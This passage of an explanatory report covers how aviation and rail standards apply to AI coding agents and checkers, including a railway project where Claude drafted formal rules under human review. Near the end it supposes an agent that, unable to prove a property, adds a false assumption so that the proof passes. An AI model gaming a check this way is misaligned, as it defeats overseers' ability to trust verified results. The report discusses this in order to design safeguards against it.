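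None of these measures shows what a reviewer would have decided without the AI. To find out, the company can have people rate a random sample before they see the AI's rating, as it would to measure triage's miss rate.

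## When aviation and rail rules let a tool's output go unchecked

A drug company that uses AI for the first read of its batch records must decide for itself how much evidence would justify trusting the AI. Aviation has a general rule for such decisions, called tool qualification, which means producing evidence that a development tool is reliable enough for engineers to use its output without fully checking it. The rule is older than coding agents and covers any tool, including code generators and programs that look for errors in code.

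Tool qualification is part of DO-178C, the standard that aircraft makers follow to show regulators that the software on board is safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) refers companies to the standard's section on tools in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. A company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a step that the standard requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains this rule. The forum is a user group of the two bodies that publish the standard, and its papers are not official policy. The paper adds that a tool needs no qualification if the company doesn't use it to meet any of the standard's objectives. This would presumably exempt a chatbot that explains an old program to a new engineer.

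### The criteria and levels

DO-178C has three criteria for tools, based on what an error in the tool could cause. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, shows how each criterion combines with the level of the aircraft software to give a tool qualification level (TQL). A failure of Level A software could cause a catastrophic accident, while a Level D failure would have minor effects.

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
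|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: the tool could fail to detect an error, and the company also uses its result to drop or reduce other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could only fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion document, DO-330, sets the objectives a tool must meet at each level, with 76 for TQL-1 and 14 for TQL-5. According to the forum, most tools are TQL-5, and a company can qualify one without evidence of how its maker developed it.

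Treating checking tools more lightly makes sense because a checker that misses an error does harm only if someone has already made that error, whereas a code generator can introduce one. This reasoning is weaker if the same language model writes and checks the code, because copies of one model often shared a misreading in the experiments on double programming.

Qualification also applies only "within the context of a specific airborne system". Vendors sell qualification evidence, but each user still has to show that it fits how they will use the tool.

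### An AI code generator and an AI checker

Suppose a coding agent writes a function that limits how far the control surfaces on an aircraft's tail can move. A failure could be catastrophic, so the software is Level A. Engineers review the source code against its requirements and test it without relying on the agent, so the agent needs no qualification even though it wrote the code. Companies usually don't qualify compilers either, because tests of the finished program verify the compiler's output.

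The company saves time writing code but still has to do all the verification. Under the forum's condition, verification must be independent of the tool, so tests written by the same agent would presumably count only after someone had reviewed them. In effect, the standard treats the agent like a human programmer, who needs no tool qualification because other people check the work.

If the company wants to stop reviewing the source code, the agent falls under criterion 1 and becomes a TQL-1 tool. The forum gives almost the same example, a program that turns diagrams into Level A source code without anyone reviewing the code against them.

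Now suppose people write the function, an AI checker reviews it, and the company skips human review when the checker reports no defects. If the checker's result replaces only that review, criterion 3 applies and the checker would be TQL-5. If the company also drops some tests because the checker reported no defects, criterion 2 applies and the level rises to TQL-4.

The company could avoid qualification by independently verifying the checker's output, but that would mean redoing the work the checker was supposed to replace. An engineer can check a reported bug on line 40 by looking at that line, but can confirm that a function has no bugs only by reviewing all of it. Meta's RADAR system also relies on an AI reviewer's verdict that code has no problems, so under DO-178C that reviewer would need qualification.

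At TQL-5, the company wouldn't have to explain how the AI checker works, but it would have to define which errors the checker detects and show that it detects them. This is possible for a conventional program that finds variables used before they have a value, but much harder for a checker meant to find any departure from the requirements. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the standard as requiring confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces. To show this, the company would first need to know how well its human reviewers perform, as with the vial inspectors under the European draft.

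*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on a related task, reviewing assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The researchers turned established review criteria into formal rules and built the prompts from them. The models were useful assistants, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to act on, and the paper concluded that they couldn't yet replace human reviewers. The models included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so newer ones would probably do better.

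Human reviewers also struggle with these documents. The assurance case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A reviewer who can't find the argument may mainly check the presentation. An AI checker could help the reviewer find the relevant evidence without the checker itself needing qualification, provided the reviewer still judges the whole argument.

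### Why a language model is hard to qualify

The toolmaker AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that DO-330 is based on DO-178. At the highest level, a company must therefore develop the tool much as it would develop aircraft software, with requirements, a design, and code that engineers can trace to both. A language model has billions of numerical weights set in training, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement. The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the same difficulty for AI on board aircraft. Conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and AI developers generally can't.

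The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains in another paper that, for TQL-1 to TQL-4, the tools used to build a tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, this could include the software used to select its training data and to train it. An aircraft maker that rents access to a model would have no way to supply the evidence needed to qualify that software.

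Even a TQL-5 tool has to behave predictably. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the minimum information a company should provide at this level includes how it ensures the tool's determinism. A company could partly achieve this by running a fixed version of a model on its own computers, set to always select the most likely next word. The same code should then get the same verdict. But renaming a variable might still change the verdict, and the company couldn't predict when.

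A company might do better to have the AI write a conventional checking program and qualify that. The program would be deterministic, and if it only needed TQL-5, the company would have to show that it detects what it is supposed to, but wouldn't have to supply evidence about how it was developed. The AI could make mistakes while writing the checker, but it would no longer judge each piece of aircraft software itself.

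### Where EASA and the FAA stand

EASA applies the same principle to AI tools. Its paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities says that tools may not need qualification if their output is "fully and independently verified" (EASA, 2026). EASA says an organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. It wants each area of aviation to have its own risk-based test for which tools need qualification. It also warns that simply placing a person in the loop is not enough, so having someone click "approve" probably wouldn't count as verification.

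EASA has yet to turn this principle into detailed rules. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "trustworthy AI tools" as an area of work for 2024 to 2027, and the agency published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post by 120magl for drone operators, says the proposal excludes AI verification tools that operate without independent human checks. If that is right, an AI checker that replaces human review could not be approved under these specifications. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

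Industry standards may add more detail. ELISA (2026), a Linux Foundation project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that a draft international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists ED-324/ARP6983, a joint aviation standard on AI that a European and an American committee planned to publish at the end of 2026.

The FAA does not appear to have published a position on the AI tools that companies use to write or check aircraft software. Its roadmap mentions using AI in system development and testing as an opportunity to improve safety. It also states that an AI with some control over a flight function "is not accountable for anything" and that its designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. As of 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for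 Comment* listed no drafts. For now, a company that uses a coding agent would have to apply the ordinary criteria in DO-178C.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that US Department of Defense guidance in force since 8 September classes AI-generated code as unverified input. People must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. This resembles the way DO-178C treats an unqualified code generator, except that the Pentagon's guidance explicitly requires a human reviewer.

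### Checking railway data with formal rules

A company doesn't have to qualify a language model if a tool it can trust checks everything the model produces. The forum's paper cites a question in DO-330 about using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a railway project built on a similar idea. Lecomte and Germain work at CLEARSY, a French company that specialises in mathematical methods for safety-critical systems.

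The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises a train's speed and applies the brakes if necessary. It depends on data about the line, such as speed limits, gradients, and the positions of balises, transponders between the rails that signal to passing trains. Correct software can still endanger a train if these data are wrong. In 2019, a French high-speed train under ETCS supervision went through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100. Investigators recommended explicitly using verification, testing and formal-proof tools in assessments of how companies validate ETCS data.

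CLEARSY's method is to write the requirements as mathematical rules and have a program called a solver check whether the data satisfy them. In the project, Anthropic's Claude drafted the rules from the ETCS specifications and also helped to write the software that converts the data for the solver. One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. In mathematical terms, for any two balises in one group on the same segment of track, the rule requires

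|position₁ − position₂| ≥ 5 m.

The solver tests every such pair and reports any that break the rule. This takes about seven seconds on a demonstration database.

The European rail standard EN 50128 sorts tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that ends up in the running software. T2 tools test or verify, so they can miss an error but can't introduce one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the finished software or its data. CLEARSY's solver has a T2 certificate, and companies can use it to verify software up to the highest safety level. The data converters have no certificate. Lecomte and Germain plan to make the case later for qualifying them under EN 50716, the standard's successor.

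In the main test, the solver applied 42 rules to a dataset with planted errors. It reported that the data satisfied 28 rules and broke seven. The other seven had nothing to check because, for example, the dataset contained no equipment of the relevant type. Each of the seven failures matched a planted error. The run took about five minutes. The solver has also applied three rules to one production database from CLEARSY's train simulator and found no errors.

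These results show that the method works, but they give little indication of how many errors it would miss. Only seven of the 42 rules detected anything, so the test doesn't show whether the other 35 can. CLEARSY could find out by planting at least one violation of every rule.

The rules also cover only part of the specification. Lecomte and Germain count 147 rules in the ETCS documents they used. The track data are enough to check 43 of them, and Claude and its reviewers have written 22 so far, or 15% of the total. The remaining 104 require information outside the project's scope, such as how the equipment on the train behaves. Another 60 rules come from engineering practice and checks on the data's consistency.

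### The eight human reviews

CLEARSY already required an engineer other than the author to review rules and input data. Lecomte and Germain extend this to what Claude writes and list eight items that people must review:

| Item | Reviewer | Example of a reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List matching each clause of the specification to its rules | Signalling engineer and specialist in the mathematical language | A clause is missing or misinterpreted |
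| 2. Rules drafted by Claude | Language specialist | A rule is looser or stricter than its clause |
| 3. Definitions that the rules use to find and combine data | Language specialist | A definition confuses a position on one segment with a position on the whole track |
| 4. Auxiliary calculations | Language specialist | A loop runs one time too many or too few |
| 5. Database exported from the simulator | Signalling engineer | Nobody knows where it came from |
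| 6. Data converted for the solver | Engineer responsible for the converter | The converted data differ from the original |
| 7. Simulator scenarios written by Claude | Signalling engineer | The simulator refuses to load the scenario, or a run shows something abnormal |
| 8. Errors reported by the solver | Language specialist and signalling engineer | The rule is wrong and the data are right |

The solver can't replace these reviews because it takes the rules and data as given. It stores distances in hundredths of a metre, so the 5-metre rule has to use 500. If Claude wrote 5, the solver would correctly confirm that all balises were at least 5 centimetres apart. Lecomte and Germain report that some early drafts of the distance rules used unscaled values.

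A rule can also be correct but incomplete. The 5-metre rule compares balises only if they are on the same segment of track, so two balises 3 metres apart would pass if a segment boundary lay between them. CLEARSY knows about this gap and plans to write rules for such cases, but the solver's result wouldn't have revealed it. Someone had to compare the rule with the specification to see which pairs it left out.

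Similarly, if the converter dropped one balise from the database, the solver would check all the others and might report no errors. Claude helped to write that converter, so reviewing the converted data is especially important. The solver rejects data that refer to missing items, and 324 automated tests check that the software reads and writes its files consistently. But both could miss a balise that disappeared along with every reference to it.

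When the solver finds an error, people have to decide whether to correct the data or the rule, much as they did with the vaccine function's failed test. A false pass is more dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to look. The eighth review covers only reported errors, so reviewers have to catch a rule that is too loose in the first four reviews.

Lecomte and Germain highlight one occasion when the automated checks stopped a mistake by Claude. It wrote a simulator scenario in the right format, but the simulator would not load it, apparently because it lacked two digital fingerprints that a separate program calculates. The check kept an invalid file out of the project. But this is weak evidence that the checks would stop a scenario with the right fingerprints and a dangerous speed limit, so a signalling engineer also reviews each scenario.

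Nobody has yet reported how long the eight reviews take in this project. Lecomte and Germain leave that to a follow-up paper, along with how many items reviewers accepted, rejected or sent back, how long corrections took, and the most common reasons for rejection. They also want to measure how much extra reviewing a weaker model would cause, since railway customers may insist on a model that runs on private computers.

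The time spent reviewing each rule will matter less if CLEARSY can reuse the rules. Suppose people spend two hours reviewing each of the 82 rules, or 164 hours in total. If the solver then replaces 60 hours of manual checking for each new railway line, but people still spend 10 hours reviewing the data and the reported errors, the company saves 50 hours per line and makes up the 164 hours on the fourth line. A drug company that needs new rules for every program would have a harder time making up the hours spent reviewing them.

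### When a proof can replace reading the code

The railway project checks data, but formal methods can also prove that a program has a particular property. A proof shows that the program gives the right answer for every input allowed by the stated assumptions, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried. A separate program can check each step of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

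For the vaccine warehouse, the property might be that the function flags a batch whenever its readings show a total of more than 30 minutes outside 2 to 8 °C. If the proof is sound, nobody needs to read the sixty lines of code to confirm this. The coding agent needs no qualification for this purpose because the proof checker verifies its work. Under aviation rules, the proof checker would need qualification because its result replaces a human review, but it is a conventional program with a precisely defined task.

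People would still have to judge whether this is the right property. As written, it doesn't cover an hour without sensor data, so a function that treats such an hour as safe could satisfy it. The proof may also assume that readings arrive once a minute, in order and in degrees Celsius. A proof about the code can't establish facts about the warehouse, so an engineer has to confirm that the sensors work this way. Someone must also check that the sensors are near the vaccine and that the warehouse system runs the function before every shipment.

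A proof also doesn't cover properties that nobody stated. Proving that the infusion pump maker's electronic signature function always records the right name and time would not rule out a hidden maintenance account. Someone would have to state and prove that there is no other route to a signature, or read the code to look for one.

Aviation and rail standards already provide for formal methods. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C on using them for verification. EN 50716 lists formal methods as highly recommended at every safety integrity level, whereas the older EN 50128 listed them as merely recommended at the two lowest levels. Vendors have begun to combine formal methods with AI. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* presents GNAT Foundry, a product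 that pairs AI-written code with formal proof in SPARK, a programming language designed for such proofs.

How much human time this saves depends mainly on how long people spend reviewing the properties and assumptions. Suppose an agent writes 5,000 lines of code and an engineer reads 200 lines an hour. Reading everything takes 25 hours. If the code has 40 properties to prove, and each takes 20 minutes to review with its assumptions, the review takes about 13 hours. This saves about 12 hours if the properties cover everything the engineer would have looked for, and less if some of the code still needs reading.

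The saving grows when the code changes, which would be particularly useful for validated systems. If the agent rewrites the program to make it faster, a human would need another 25 hours to read it. With proofs, the company can keep the same 40 properties, have the agent prove them again, and run the checker. People would need to confirm that the properties and assumptions still apply, but they wouldn't have to review them from the beginning.

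The agent must not be able to change the properties or assumptions without approval. If the agent can't prove that the temperature function flags every spoiled batch, it could add the assumption that no readings are ever missing. The proof would then succeed, and the checker would correctly accept it. CLEARSY lets Claude propose changes to CLEARSY's rules, but the rules become authoritative only after the solver and a human reviewer have checked them. A drug company could do the same by keeping the properties and assumptions in a file the agent can read but not edit, and requiring the process owner and an independent engineer to approve every change.
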